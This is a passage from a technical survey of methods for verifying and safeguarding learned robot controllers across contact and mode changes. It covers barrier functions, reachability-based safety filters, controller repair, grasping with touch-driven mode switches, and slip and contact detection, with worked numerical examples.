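| New network for mode q that meets the old post-region | q | None |
| New network for mode q that needs a larger post-region | q | From q to every mode that can follow |
| New friction in mode q, same reset maps | q | None, if the old post-region still holds |
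| New reset map from q to q′ | None | From q to q′ |
| New mode r that the robot can enter from q | q and r | Into and out of r |

The last row includes q because adding a mode also adds a guard. If an engineer adds a mode for a toe catching on a cable, the old proof for the swinging leg no longer shows that the leg reaches its post-region without meeting a guard.

An unreliable mode predictor weakens this advantage. Since the wrong controller may run in any mode, the proof for a mode depends on the predictor and on every network it might select there. The LiDAR car's 90-degree network also drives on straights, and it may drive the first part of a sharp turn before the corner is visible. Retraining it could therefore require redoing the proofs for all five modes. If the mode were known exactly, the proofs for the sharp turns would still hold.

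### Steering into the next region

Meng and Fan manage each hand-over while the robot is running. Each mode has a learned controller, a learned Lyapunov function V and a set of adjustable targets, such as a speed or a waypoint. Before each mode change, a planner chooses targets that should put the robot inside the next mode's region of attraction.

To find that region, they simulate 1,000 to 10,000 starting states for each choice of targets. They look for the largest level c such that every simulated starting state with V below c ends within a small distance ε of the target state. They train another network to predict c from the targets, so the planner does not have to repeat the simulations.

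The planner needs a margin because the robot leaves a mode near its target state and not exactly at it. Suppose the reset map enlarges differences by at most a factor K, and V for the next mode lies between α and β times the distance from that mode's target. If the robot left the current mode exactly at its target state, the reset would put it at some state z. The theorem requires

V(z) ≤ (α/β)·c − α·K·ε.

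With α = 1, β = 2, K = 2, c = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.48, less than half the level at the edge of the region. In their experiments, Meng and Fan use fixed values instead, 0.9 for α/β and 0.01 for the last term, because computing the true values for every choice of targets takes too long. The planner therefore enforces an approximation of the theorem's condition.

Meng and Fan tested the method on a car driving over dry and icy segments, a pogobot (a robot that hops on one springy leg) in 25 mazes, and a two-legged walker. The road segments were 7.5 to 37.5 metres long, with a friction coefficient of either 1 or 0.1. In one run, the car slowed and steered slightly left before an icy bend, and it stayed on the road while the other controllers left it. Across the three tests, they report better results than most alternatives, including reinforcement learning. Their controller ran 10 to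 50 times faster than model predictive control, which recomputes a plan at every step. Training took three to six hours.

For the hopping robot, such a planner could avoid the strip between 2.2 and 2.3 metres per second without any new landing proof. The robot cannot slow its fall once it is in the air, so the planner would have to choose a lower hop at the previous push-off.

### Barrier functions joined at the jumps

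Barrier functions can also obey the hand-over rule. Each mode q has its own function h_q, which meets the usual barrier condition while the mode lasts. At a mode change, the extra condition is

h_q′(R(x)) ≥ 0 for every state x on the guard with h_q(x) ≥ 0.

For the dropped ball, let H = x₁ + x₂²/(2g), where x₁ is the height and x₂ the velocity. H is the height the ball could reach with its current energy. It stays constant in flight, and a bounce with a coefficient of restitution of 0.8 multiplies it by 0.64. To keep the ball below 0.7 metres after the first bounce, take h₂ = 0.7 − H for the second flight. The condition at the bounce then allows h₁ = 1.09 − H for the first flight, because 0.64 × 1.09 is just under 0.7. At the start, h₁ is positive for a drop from 1 metre and negative for a drop from 1.2 metres.

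Unlike the method of Ivanov and colleagues, a barrier function cannot show that the robot makes progress. But it requires less to be proved, and a safety filter can use the same function to replace dangerous commands.

A network can learn h_q from sampled states, and the samples can support a proof if they are dense enough. Suppose the quantity in a condition changes by at most L per unit of distance, and no state is further than ε from a sample. If the condition holds at every sample with a margin of at least L·ε, it holds everywhere. This works in a few dimensions, but for a quadruped with 18 coordinates and 18 velocities, a grid with just two points along each axis has 2³⁶ samples, about 69 billion. The condition at the jump needs its own samples, since a randomly chosen state almost never has a foot at exactly zero height.

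### Repairing a controller after a failed check

When a proof fails because the controller is at fault, blocking the last dangerous command may come too late, as when a car is already going too fast to avoid a collision by braking. Retraining can correct the earlier behaviour, but it may alter the controller everywhere and cause new failures. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) change only the parts of a controller that prevent the proof from succeeding.

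Their method, ReachECO, applies to controllers that divide the state space into cells and give one fixed command in each. It computes the reachable set forwards until part of it could become unsafe, then searches for other commands that would keep that part safe. If it finds none, it goes back one step and searches again, looking one step further ahead. A solver combines the changes so that each cell still has a single command. The reachability calculation then resumes from the earliest step the changes affect.

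Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller the method returns as repaired is safe under the model for the number of steps verified. On a car-following task, they repaired all five trained controllers and certified them as safe for unlimited time. When they supplied the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, the repair took about 2 seconds and changed the command in 8% of the cells, while retraining with the same information changed it in 97%.

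In another task, a simulated car completed 1,000 test runs without a violation, but the reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. The repair changed 39 cells and took 42 seconds. Kresse and colleagues note that the violation may have been a rare real failure or a product of the analysis, which overestimates the reachable set.

The same procedure could in principle repair a failed hand-over if the engineer declares arrivals above 2.2 metres per second unsafe and lets the method alter the push-off. Its tests so far have involved no contact and only a few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name scaling to higher dimensions as the main open problem.

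### The reach of verification tools in 2026

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), from an annual comparison of verification tools, describes how CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach performed on 12 systems with neural controllers.

None of the 12 systems includes an impact or a reset of the physical state. Ten are cars, aircraft, pendulums and other machines that each follow a single set of smooth differential equations. The spacecraft docking task does too, and it ends long before the two craft could touch, because it starts at least 99 metres out and lasts 40 seconds, in which a craft that obeys the speed limit covers about 20 metres. The last, an aircraft collision-avoidance task called VerticalCAS, moves in one-second steps and switches among nine networks according to the previous advice to the pilot. This is a hand-over between learned controllers,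 but the aircraft's height and climb rate do not jump. Neither CORA nor JuliaReach supports such switching directly, so their developers wrote special code for it.

Even without contact, the tools differ widely on the harder tasks:

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor reaches and holds a height | 33 s | 3,466 s | Not proved |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | Not proved | 67 s | 825 s |
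| Navigation, standard training | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
| Navigation, training on sets of states | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | Not proved | No result | Not proved |

The two navigation rows show how much the training method can speed up verification. The second controller learned from whole sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the first. The networks in all 12 tasks are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Sasaki and colleagues report that the tasks the tools can solve have barely changed since 2025.

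These tasks include no impacts, but the tools may still be able to handle them. Flow*, which CROWN-Reach uses for the motion of the plant, can analyse hybrid systems, and Ivanov and colleagues relied on this. However, the comparison did not test how well the tools handle a neural controller and a landing foot together.

Faster reachability methods can handle larger systems. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) compute reachable sets on a graphics processor for systems with up to 72 state variables. The largest system is a group of six quadrotors pulled towards one another as if by springs, with no contact. Computing the sets for two seconds of flight takes 0.2 seconds, and the resulting position ranges are on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated flights. For an arm with ten joints and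 40 state variables, the sets are looser, up to about twice as wide as the simulated ones at the tip of the arm.

In Shen and Chou's manipulation task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block across a surface, in simulation and on hardware. A neural network learns from random pushes how the block moves, and the method has no modes, guards or reset maps for the contact. Shen and Chou state that their guarantees hold for the learned dynamics, and they suggest adding measured bounds on the network's errors.

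If someone puts the block on a rougher table, it no longer moves as the network predicts, but the computed sets stay the same. An engineer has no guard at which to run a hand-over check, so the change would show up only as a growing difference between predicted and observed motion.

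## A two-link walker and a quadruped with safe sets computed across mode changes

Under the hand-over rule, someone has to propose a certified starting set for every mode. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes such sets directly. It starts from the failure states and works backwards in time, through the mode changes, to find every state from which the robot might be unable to avoid failure. The remaining states form the largest safe set the model allows.

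### Braking in front of a wall

Suppose a wheeled robot drives straight at a wall. Its state is its distance p from the wall and its speed v towards it. The brakes can decelerate it at up to 4 metres per second squared, while a disturbance, such as an uneven floor, may accelerate it towards the wall at up to 1 metre per second squared. The failure set contains all states with p below zero.

The value function V gives the closest the robot will come to the wall if it brakes as well as possible and the disturbance pushes as hard as possible. This is a game in which the robot maximises V and the disturbance minimises it. The disturbance can depend on the robot's current command but not on later ones. Here the worst push leaves 3 metres per second squared of braking, so the robot needs v²/6 metres to stop, and V = p − v²/6.

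At 2 metres per second, the robot needs 67 centimetres to stop. If it is 1 metre from the wall, V is 0.33 and it can stop in time. If it is half a metre away, V is −0.17 and the worst push causes a collision whatever the robot does. The states with V below zero form the backward reachable tube, from which the robot is not guaranteed to avoid failure. A robot that starts outside the tube stays safe if it brakes fully whenever V reaches zero.

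Now suppose the last metre of floor before the wall is wet, and the worst push there leaves only 1 metre per second squared of braking. In the wet mode V = p − v²/2, so the robot must enter the wet patch at no more than 1.41 metres per second. This also limits its speed on the dry floor. At 1.5 metres from the wall, the limit is 3 metres per second if calculated for a dry floor alone, but only 2.24 if calculated across both modes. A robot travelling at 2.5 metres per second at that point would still be moving at 1.8 metres per second when it reached the wet patch, and it would hit the wall.

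### Switches the robot chooses and switches it cannot avoid

Most robots have no such simple formula for V, so a program computes it on a grid of states in small time steps. *Computation of Regions of Attraction for Hybrid Limit Cycles Using Reachability* (Choi, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) extended this calculation to states that jump at contact. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems with Controlled and Forced Transitions* (Borquez, Peng and colleagues, 2023) then added multiple modes. A controlled transition is one the robot may choose, such as changing from walking to crawling. A forced transition happens when the state reaches a guard, as at touchdown. Either kind can have a reset map.

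Borquez and colleagues write their main equation for a goal the robot should reach, so in this version the robot tries to make V small. Let ℓ(x) be the distance from the goal, zero or negative inside it. V(x, i, t) is the smallest distance the robot can guarantee to achieve before the deadline, starting at time t in state x and mode i. While the robot can stay in mode i, V satisfies

min{ ℓ(x) − V(x, i, t), minⱼ V(Rᵢⱼ(x), j, t) − V(x, i, t), ∂V/∂t + max_d min_u ∇V·fᵢ(x, u, d) } = 0.

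This is a variational inequality: none of the three terms may be negative, and at least one must be zero.

- The term with ℓ compares the robot's present distance from the goal with the best distance it can guarantee. It is zero when the robot can't guarantee getting any closer.
- The next term compares V with its value after the best available switch to another mode j, with reset map Rᵢⱼ. The term is zero when switching now is the best choice.
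- The last term is the rate at which V changes as the robot moves, with the command u chosen to lower it and the disturbance d chosen to raise it. It is zero when continuing in the same mode is best.

When the robot has to leave mode i, the equation V(x, i, t) = minₖ V(Rᵢₖ(x), k, t) replaces the inequality. The state before the switch takes the value of the state after it, just as the speed limit on the wet floor carried over to the dry floor. For a failure set, the robot maximizes V and the disturbance minimizes it, so the robot picks the switch with the largest V.

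Borquez and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot dog that has to get past a table. It walks at 3 metres per second and crawls at 1, and in the model it freezes permanently if it walks into the table. It can reach a goal 5 metres away in five seconds by crawling all the way. If it can switch between modes, it can cover 7 metres in three seconds by walking for one second, crawling under the table for one second and walking for another. The calculation finds this mode sequence without anyone specifying it.

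Sometimes the robot doesn't control which transition happens, for instance when either foot of a diagonal pair may land first. Borquez and colleagues note that the calculation can then take the maximum over forced transitions instead of the minimum, so that it assumes the worst listed outcome. As with the hand-over rule, the order of contacts then doesn't need to be fixed in advance if the model lists every contact.

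Adding modes slows the computation far less than adding state variables does. Computing time grows with the square of the number of modes, so a quadruped's 16 contact modes mean 256 combinations at each grid point, regardless of how many sequences the modes allow. Each new state variable multiplies the size of the grid. Borquez and colleagues used about 700,000 grid points for a one-legged jumping robot with four state variables, and the calculation took 7.5 minutes. A quadruped has 36 positions and velocities, which makes a grid as impractical here as it was for sampling barrier functions.

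### A value function learned for a two-link walker

The two-link walker, one of the simplest walking robots, has two straight legs and a motor at the joint between them. Two angles and two angular velocities describe its state. When the swinging leg lands, the reset map changes the velocities and swaps the roles of the legs. *Regions of Attraction for Hybrid Limit Cycles of Walking Robots* (2010) estimated regions of attraction for such a walker with sum-of-squares programming, which searches for polynomial certificates. Choi and colleagues report that reachability yields larger regions than earlier methods.

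Computing V on a grid is slow even with four state variables, because the walker's velocities change quickly and the calculation needs a fine grid to remain numerically stable. Each gait also needs its own calculation. Xia, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Gait Switching and Enhanced Stabilization of Walking Robots with Deep Learning-based Reachability*, put the time at 12 hours per gait. They replaced the grid with a neural network that takes time, state and a gait parameter as inputs and returns V. The gait parameter is the angle of the standing leg at touchdown, about 4 to 8 degrees, which sets the step length.

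The goal is a small set of states around the chosen gait, from which an existing controller can restore it. All states from which the walker can reach this set therefore belong to the gait's region of attraction. The network learns V without examples of correct values. Training samples times, states and gaits at random and penalises the network in four cases:

- V violates the reachability equation between landings.
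- V differs from ℓ(x) when no time remains.
- V just before a landing differs from V just after it.
- V increases when the walker has more time.

The penalty at landings incorporates the reset map into the training. The equation contains derivatives of V, so the network uses sine functions, whose derivatives are smooth. Xia and colleagues divided the half-second time span into four parts and trained a network for each, because a single network tends to lose accuracy far from the time at which V is known. Training took 32 hours for the whole range of gaits, which is less time than the grid would need for three gaits.

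Xia and colleagues then started the simulated walker from 6,600 states, 13.7% of which were in the learned region of attraction for one gait. Their controller predicts the state one step ahead under different possible commands and picks the command that leads to the lowest V. It brought the walker back to the gait within two steps from 25.7% of the starting states. They report that this success rate is 10% higher than those of a standard walking controller and a model predictive controller.

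The learned regions also determine when the walker changes gait. If a push takes the state outside the region for the current gait, the program switches to the gait with the lowest V. In the simulations, this kept the walker upright after pushes that made it fall without switching. If V is above zero for every gait, the program issues a warning that stable walking is no longer assured.

### What a learned value function guarantees

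V ≤ 0 would prove that the walker can return to its gait if the value function were exact, but with a learned function it is only a prediction. Xia and colleagues adjusted the function after training until 95% of simulated starts inside the region where V ≤ 0 succeeded. At that rate, about 45 of the 907 test states inside the region would lead to failure. They acknowledge that learned regions cannot precisely guarantee safety.

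In theory, the best command follows the slope of V, but a controller built that way did not work well because small errors in V produced larger errors in its slope. Xia and colleagues therefore compare predicted states instead. Errors can also spread across a landing, since training pushes V before the landing to match V after it.

The grid also introduces errors, so its solution is not an exact standard for judging the network. The 95% figure comes from simulated tests. It includes the effects of learning errors on the modelled walker, but not those of a wrong leg mass or a softer floor.

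### A filter around any controller

A safe set can also protect a robot whose controller nobody has analysed. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (Borquez, Peng and Bansal, 2026) introduces a hybrid least-restrictive filter that sits between the robot and its nominal controller, which can be a trained neural network. V is again defined relative to a failure set, so states with V ≥ 0 are safe.

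When the nominal controller requests a mode change, the filter applies the reset map and looks up V for the resulting state. If V is at least zero, the filter allows the change. Otherwise it selects the option with the highest V, which may be to stay in the current mode. It applies the same check to forced transitions with more than one possible destination. The filter then passes on the controller's command while V is above zero, and replaces it with the safest available command when V reaches zero.

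The proof is short because V already describes the best the robot can do. If V is nonnegative now, some switch or command keeps it nonnegative, and the filter uses that option whenever the nominal controller's choice would make it negative. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller makes its choices, so engineers can retrain the controller without recomputing V, whereas Ivanov and colleagues' method needs a new proof for every retrained network.

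In one simulation, a jumping robot pushes itself forward along the ground towards obstacles taller than its leg. It cannot steer in the air, so the filter has to give it enough speed before take-off to clear the obstacles. In another, a spacecraft's thrusters fire for 60 seconds and then need 300 seconds to cool down. The nominal controller does nothing, and the filter starts the thrusters in time to avoid collisions. Each decision takes less than 0.2 milliseconds because the filter only looks up values computed in advance.

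### The limits of "any controller"

The theorem covers any nominal controller, but only on a robot that behaves like the model. In the wall example, the filter lets the robot enter the wet patch at 1.41 metres per second, where V is exactly zero. If spilled oil has reduced the braking there from 2 to 0.5 metres per second squared, the robot hits the wall at 1 metre per second, even with no push. V falls below zero as soon as the braking is too weak, but by then the brakes are fully on and the filter has no better command.

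The missing 1.5 metres per second squared of braking exceeds the allowed disturbance of 1, so the theorem doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply if a reset map is wrong or a guard is in the wrong place. If a mode is missing from the model, the filter has no value function for it and keeps using one from a listed mode.

The theorem also assumes that the filter has the exact state and V, and no delay. On a real robot, the filter needs a margin above zero because sensors have errors, the grid is coarse and the filter acts only at intervals. Borquez and colleagues tested the filter in simulation, and their experiments with a real quadruped used a planner based on the same kind of calculation.

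### A quadruped on an obstacle course

That planner chooses a gait and a velocity for the robot's body, and a separate controller moves the legs. In the first experiments, Borquez and colleagues gave the robot two routes to a goal, a fast one over a slope and a slower one along the ground. The planner chose the slope and switched to a slower gait for a tight turn at its end. The researchers then put paper on the slope to make it slippery, increased the disturbance bound for the slope mode, and recomputed the safe set. The new calculation ruled out the slope, and the robot took the ground route.

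This revalidation worked because someone entered the known change into the model. The guarantee also assumed that the robot's position was known exactly, and errors in the position estimate led to accidental collisions during the experiments.

These early calculations treated obstacles as places where the robot freezes, as in the example with the table. Such a model gives no instructions to a robot that someone has dragged into an obstacle region. The 2026 version replaces it with a reach-avoid calculation. Let g be zero or negative at the goal, and let b be zero or positive in the failure set. Each trajectory gets the score

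min over s of max{ g(x(s)), max over r ≤ s of b(x(r)) }.

The score is negative only if the robot is inside the goal at some time and has stayed out of the failure set until then. The robot minimises the score and the disturbance maximises it. In the experiments, the robot recovered after people dragged it to the edge of an obstacle.

The 2026 course had poles to weave around, a slope, an overhang and slippery gravel. The planner used four modes: normal walking, climbing, crawling and a gait with faster steps for the gravel. It described the robot by its two position coordinates, heading and forward speed. Computing the solution for a 90-second run on a grid of 980,000 points took about seven hours.

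In simulation, Borquez and colleagues compared the planner with three alternatives over 100 runs at each disturbance level. The table shows the percentage of runs reaching the goal that had no collisions.

| Disturbance | Reach-avoid planner | Model predictive control | The same with a barrier function | Sampling-based planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99% | 100% | 2% |
| 0.2 m/s | 99% | 84% | 90% | 17% |
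| 0.4 m/s | 81% | 48% | 44% | 15% |

The planner was much safer than the alternatives under strong disturbances, but the robot still collided in 19% of runs with disturbances of 0.4 metres per second, even though the planner's calculation allowed for up to 0.5. Borquez and colleagues explain that the walking controller did not follow the planned velocity exactly, and that this error and the applied disturbance could together exceed the bound. The robot went about 5 centimetres into the obstacles on average, half the grid spacing.

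In tests on the real robot, a model predictive controller moved the legs in ten trials and a policy trained by reinforcement learning moved them in another ten. People pushed and held the robot during the trials, and it reached the goal without a collision in all twenty. This is encouraging, but ten successes with the learned policy are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%.

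The four modes describe gaits and terrain, not which feet are on the ground. The model has no variable for the body's roll, so it can't represent a fall to the side. It represents footfalls and slips only as errors of up to 0.5 metres per second in the body's horizontal velocity. The calculation therefore protects against collisions with mapped obstacles as long as the learned policy keeps the robot upright and roughly on course. An engineer would have to check that the velocity errors still stay below 0.5 metres per second after retraining the policy, and repeat the seven-hour calculation after moving an obstacle.

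### Contacts with random outcomes

Worst-case planning doesn't suit rare faults, because if a damper in a robot's leg may fail at any landing, the calculation has to assume that it fails at every landing. *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Xia and Cosner, 2026) uses probabilities instead. In the systems it studies, the state moves with some randomness until it reaches a guard, where contact occurs and the state jumps to a random new value. The controller acts only at these contacts, and its command changes the probabilities of the possible outcomes.

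Their certificate is a function V that satisfies five conditions, for some λ greater than 1:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least λ at every unsafe state.
- Between contacts, V decreases on average at no less than a fixed rate ζ.
- At each contact, some available command keeps the average of V after the jump no higher than V before it.

The conditions on motion and contact only need to hold at states outside the target where V is below λ. A controller that always uses a suitable command then reaches the target before any unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. This bound is 90% for λ = 10 and 95% for λ = 20.

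The reasoning is similar to that for a gambler who starts with one coin in a game that is never in his favour, and whose chance of ever holding λ coins is at most 1/λ. V likewise has at most a 1/λ chance of rising from 1 to λ, which it must do before the robot can reach an unsafe state. V cannot decrease forever because it is never negative, so the run ends after an average time of at most 1/ζ. If V has not reached λ when the run ends, the robot has reached the target.

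Like Ivanov and colleagues, Xia and Cosner have to exclude Zeno behaviour, so they require every jump to leave the guard by a minimum distance or at a minimum speed.

The certificate can be used to shield any policy. At each contact, the shield calculates the average V that would follow from the policy's command. If that average is no higher than the current V, the shield lets the command through. Otherwise, it substitutes a command that meets this condition. The probability bound then holds for the shielded policy, regardless of how the original policy was trained.

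Xia and Cosner demonstrate the method in three simulations:

| | Probe among debris | Hopping robot | Dribbled ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | A probe leaves on one side and a recovery system puts it back | The robot lands with too much energy | A kick when the ball has nearly stopped |
| Random outcome | 10% of recoveries put the probe into debris | The damper fails at 0.3% of landings, and launch speed varies | Speed and direction of the kick vary |
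| Certified probability of success | 80% within a computed region | 90% | 95% |
| Result | The region covers 93.6% of the true one | 5,998 of 6,000 runs reached the target, and none failed | All 200 shielded runs succeeded, while 68 of 200 unshielded runs ended in collisions |

For the probe and the hopping robot, a program searched for V by checking the conditions at grid points, and a separate verifier then checked the spaces between them. The verifier found violations in both cases, and Xia and Cosner corrected the certificates. The bounds can be very loose. The hopping robot needed 13.8 landings on average, but the theory guarantees only that the average is at most 1,144. The shield can also replace many of the controller's actions, as it did with 60% of the kicks in the dribbling task.

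As with the filter, the guarantee for an arbitrary policy depends on the model, which here includes the probabilities. When the hopping robot's damper fails, the leg adds 3% to the robot's energy regardless of the command. If the damper were permanently broken, the shield would keep approving commands because failures are rare in its model, and the robot would exceed its energy limit after about 23 landings. At a failure rate of 0.3%, the damper would fail on three given landings in a row about once in 37 million times, so an engineer who saw this happen would have good reason to measure the rate again.

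## A robot hand that reads its mode from touch

The filter that Borquez and colleagues proved safe looks up its values by mode, so it needs the robot's current mode as an input. A robot hand has to estimate its mode from touch signals, which can be late or wrong.

*Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) describes a grasping controller whose mode changes depend on such signals. It moves a seven-joint arm and an eleven-joint hand. Every 20 milliseconds, it takes a nominal command towards the nearest of several stored grasps and finds the joint velocities closest to that command that satisfy a list of barrier conditions. These conditions keep the hand from colliding with itself, the table and nearby obstacles. In some modes they also keep it away from the object.

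The controller has no learned part. A formula for the distance to the stored grasps gives the nominal command, and hand-written rules determine the mode. As with the filter of Borquez and colleagues, a trained policy could supply the nominal command without affecting the safety proof. The proof assumes that the final velocities change gradually with the state and that some command always satisfies every condition.

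### Four modes and what the hand may touch

Each finger has a contact indicator, which is 1 when the finger touches the object and 0 otherwise. Every mode change after the first depends on these indicators.

| Mode | Motion | Constraints involving the object | Next mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | The open hand approaches a stored grasp | The whole hand stays clear of the object | Close, once the hand is near enough to the grasp |
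| Close | The fingers close | Fingertips may reach the surface but not enter it | Hold, once three fingers touch |
| Hold | The arm stops, and only fingers without contact keep closing | Grasp quality may fall only slightly | Lift, after three fingers have touched for 1 second, or close, after fewer than two have touched for 60 milliseconds |
| Lift | The arm raises the object by 12 centimetres | Grasp quality as in hold, and the object stays clear of the table and obstacles | None |

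The hand may touch the object once the close mode starts, so the controller switches off the constraints that keep the finger links away from the object, cuts the palm's margin to 5 millimetres and gives each fingertip a constraint with no margin. The constraints on self-collision, the workspace and obstacles stay on in every mode. The stored closing posture would put the fingers deep inside the object, so each finger keeps moving until its own constraint stops it at the surface.

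The hybrid system's state includes the timers, because a guard that depends on how long a contact has lasted can't be defined by joint angles alone. The 60-millisecond timer spans three control steps, so a single wrong reading cannot make the hand let go.

Grasp quality is a margin that measures the weakest push or twist the contacts could fail to resist. In *FIRMGrasp*, Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026) calculate this margin for unusually low friction. In the grasping trials they used a friction coefficient of 0.52, the average of the lowest tenth of an assumed distribution around 0.70. If that distribution is right, a positive margin guarantees at least a 90% probability that the contacts can resist small pushes in every direction. The margin predicted real success only modestly, ranking a successful grasp above a failed one 78% of the time in a picking test and 63% in a shaking test, where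 guessing would give 50%.

### Fifty simulated objects

The controller lifted 46 of 50 simulated objects, each with an obstacle beside the approach path. In two of the four failures, the hand did not get three fingers onto the object within 14 seconds. In the other two, the hand reached hold but never met the condition for lifting. These runs did not enforce the grasp-quality constraint, and only 37 of the 48 grasps that reached hold had a margin of zero or more.

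With the constraint on, the controller lifted 45 objects and gave up one, a box in a three-finger grip. The margin fell from 0.0015 to −0.32 during hold, after which no command could satisfy all the constraints, and the hand stopped. A separate physics simulation suggests that stopping was right. An object in an uncertified three-finger grip fell out under its own weight, while a certified grasp from another trial withstood an upward pull of one and a half times the object's weight.

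In theory, the margin never falls more than 0.02 below its value at the start of hold. In one of the 45 lifts it fell by 0.06, when the set of touching fingers changed. Such a change makes the margin jump, which a barrier condition can't prevent.

The main trials did not test bad touch signals. They took place in a simulation where the joints follow every command exactly and the object moves with the hand during the lift, so it can't slip. The touch indicators were computed from geometry and switched to 1 when a fingertip was within 6 millimetres of the surface. For a finger moving at 0.1 metres per second, the indicator could switch up to 60 milliseconds before the finger touches the surface, whereas a real touch sensor responds after contact.

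Correct indicators can also be insufficient, because the guard counts fingers without checking which ones they are. In a trial on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, three fingers touched before the thumb arrived, and the hand entered hold with a grasp that had a negative margin.

### Ten newtons from a 20-millisecond delay

Suppose a finger closes at 0.1 metres per second and its touch sensor responds 20 milliseconds after contact. The finger travels another 2 millimetres in that time. If the finger and object together have a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre, this produces 10 newtons of unplanned force, roughly the weight of a litre of water.

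In general, the force is F = k·v·Δ, where k is the stiffness, v the closing speed and Δ the delay. If the signal arrives just after a control step, the hand may not react for nearly another 20 milliseconds, and the force approaches 20 newtons. To keep the force below 2 newtons with a total delay of 20 milliseconds, the finger has to close at no more than 2 centimetres per second.

The fingertip constraint should prevent any such force, but it relies on a model of where the surface is. If the object is 2 millimetres nearer than the model predicts, the calculated clearance stays positive while the finger presses into it.

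### False contacts, missed contacts and slips

If two fingers have a grip and a third finger's sensor falsely signals contact, the hand counts three contacts and enters hold, which stops the third finger in mid-air. A brief false signal does little harm, because the 1-second timer restarts whenever the count drops below three and the finger then continues to close. If the sensor is stuck, the hand lifts the object with two fingers. The quality constraint won't detect this if its calculation also includes the third finger. Lift has no exit, so the controller can't try the grasp again.

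When a sensor misses a real contact, the finger keeps closing towards a target inside the object, and only the modelled surface can stop it. With the same 2-millimetre error in the object's position, the force again reaches 10 newtons, however slowly the finger moves. The count may never reach three, and then the hand doesn't lift, which is safe if the object can bear the pressure. A contact during reach, such as a knuckle knocking the object over, has no effect on the controller, because the only guard for leaving reach mode depends on distance.

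A slip can leave every contact indicator at 1, since a sliding object still touches the fingers. None of the four modes represents a slip. The quality calculation still uses the object's old position in the palm and the assumed friction, so the margin can stay positive while the object slides out. The hand needs a slip detector and a mode that defines its response to a detected slip, since better contact indicators would not help.

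### Sensing contact through the motors

Many robots have no touch sensors and estimate contact forces from joint torques. The equations of motion would give the outside force if the accelerations were known, but accelerations calculated from noisy velocities are unreliable. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) therefore uses a momentum observer, which compares the robot's momentum with the momentum it would have if only the motors, gravity and its own motion affected it, and attributes the difference to contact.

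The estimate lags behind the true force. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) gives the relation as

(1/K)·dF̂/dt + F̂ = F,

where F is the true force, F̂ the estimate and K a gain that the engineer chooses. In the example above, the force on the closing finger grows by 500 newtons per second. With K at 50 per second and a contact threshold of 2 newtons, the estimate crosses the threshold after 14 milliseconds, when the true force is already 7 newtons. Doubling K cuts this to about 10 milliseconds and 5 newtons, but it also amplifies noise, which can cause false contacts. A low gain leads to late or missed ones.

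The contact threshold requires a similar choice. *Robust Localization, Mapping, and Navigation for Quadruped Robots* (2025) sets a separate threshold for each foot. In *DogLegs* (2025), a single force threshold produced false contacts in a test on an asphalt road, and motion sensors on the legs helped remove them. *Contact-Anchored Proprioceptive Odometry for Legged and Wheel-Legged Robots* (2026) adds a confidence value to the yes-or-no contact signal. This value rises from 0 at 30% of the threshold force to 1 at 130%, so other parts of the software can give less weight to a doubtful contact.

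### How long a slip goes unnoticed

Slip detectors sense slip from vibrations or from changes in the pattern of pressure on the fingertip. According to a review, *Representing Data in Robotic Tactile Perception* (2025), keeping the spatial pattern in the data makes detection more accurate but processing slower.

*SlipSense* (2026) measured the delay of a learned detector at five slip speeds, with 31 to 37 slips at each speed. The last column below is the speed multiplied by the longest delay.

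| Slip speed | Mean delay | Longest delay | Distance slipped in the longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm/s | 62 ms | 442 ms | 0.9 mm |
| 5 mm/s | 28 ms | 163 ms | 0.8 mm |
| 10 mm/s | 14 ms | 113 ms | 1.1 mm |
| 15 mm/s | 24 ms | 146 ms | 2.2 mm |
| 18 mm/s | 12 ms | 83 ms | 1.5 mm |

Slow slips take longest to detect, but the object moves less than a millimetre before detection. This is reassuring only if the slip stays slow. The test machine moved at a set speed, whereas a heavy object that starts to slide may accelerate.

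Detectors also miss slips. *FORTE* (2025) reports no false alarms and 93% overall accuracy over 310 grasping trials, but its other summary figures imply that its detector missed about one slip in six. The detector missed three slips in 20 trials with raw eggs and apples.

A delay measured in bench tests may not hold for the working robot. In controlled trials, *Reactive Slip Control in Multifingered Grasping* (2026) measured a detection delay of 20.4 ± 6 milliseconds and estimated about 30 milliseconds for the whole response. In experiments with the complete system, data arrived in chunks and the delay grew to between 100 and 400 milliseconds. An object in free fall drops 4 millimetres in 30 milliseconds, 5 centimetres in 100 and 78 centimetres in 400. Safety evidence based on the 30-millisecond figure would have to be redone before anyone used the complete system, even though the hand, controller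 and equations of motion are the same.

### Kalman filters that pass through an impact

A robot can predict contact instead of waiting for a sensor to signal it. A Kalman filter keeps a best estimate of the state and a covariance matrix that describes the estimate's uncertainty. It moves both forward with the equations of motion, then corrects them with each measurement. *The Salted Kalman Filter* (2020) extends the method to hybrid systems. When the estimate reaches a guard, the filter applies the reset map to the estimate and the saltation matrix to the covariance.

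Simulations compared the Salted Kalman Filter with a filter that used only the derivative of the reset map. On a simple system with two modes, the Salted Kalman Filter was more accurate in 76 of 80 combinations of noise and time step, and the other four showed no significant difference. On a hopping robot with a springy leg, it was more accurate in all 36 combinations. The gains came mainly just after mode changes.

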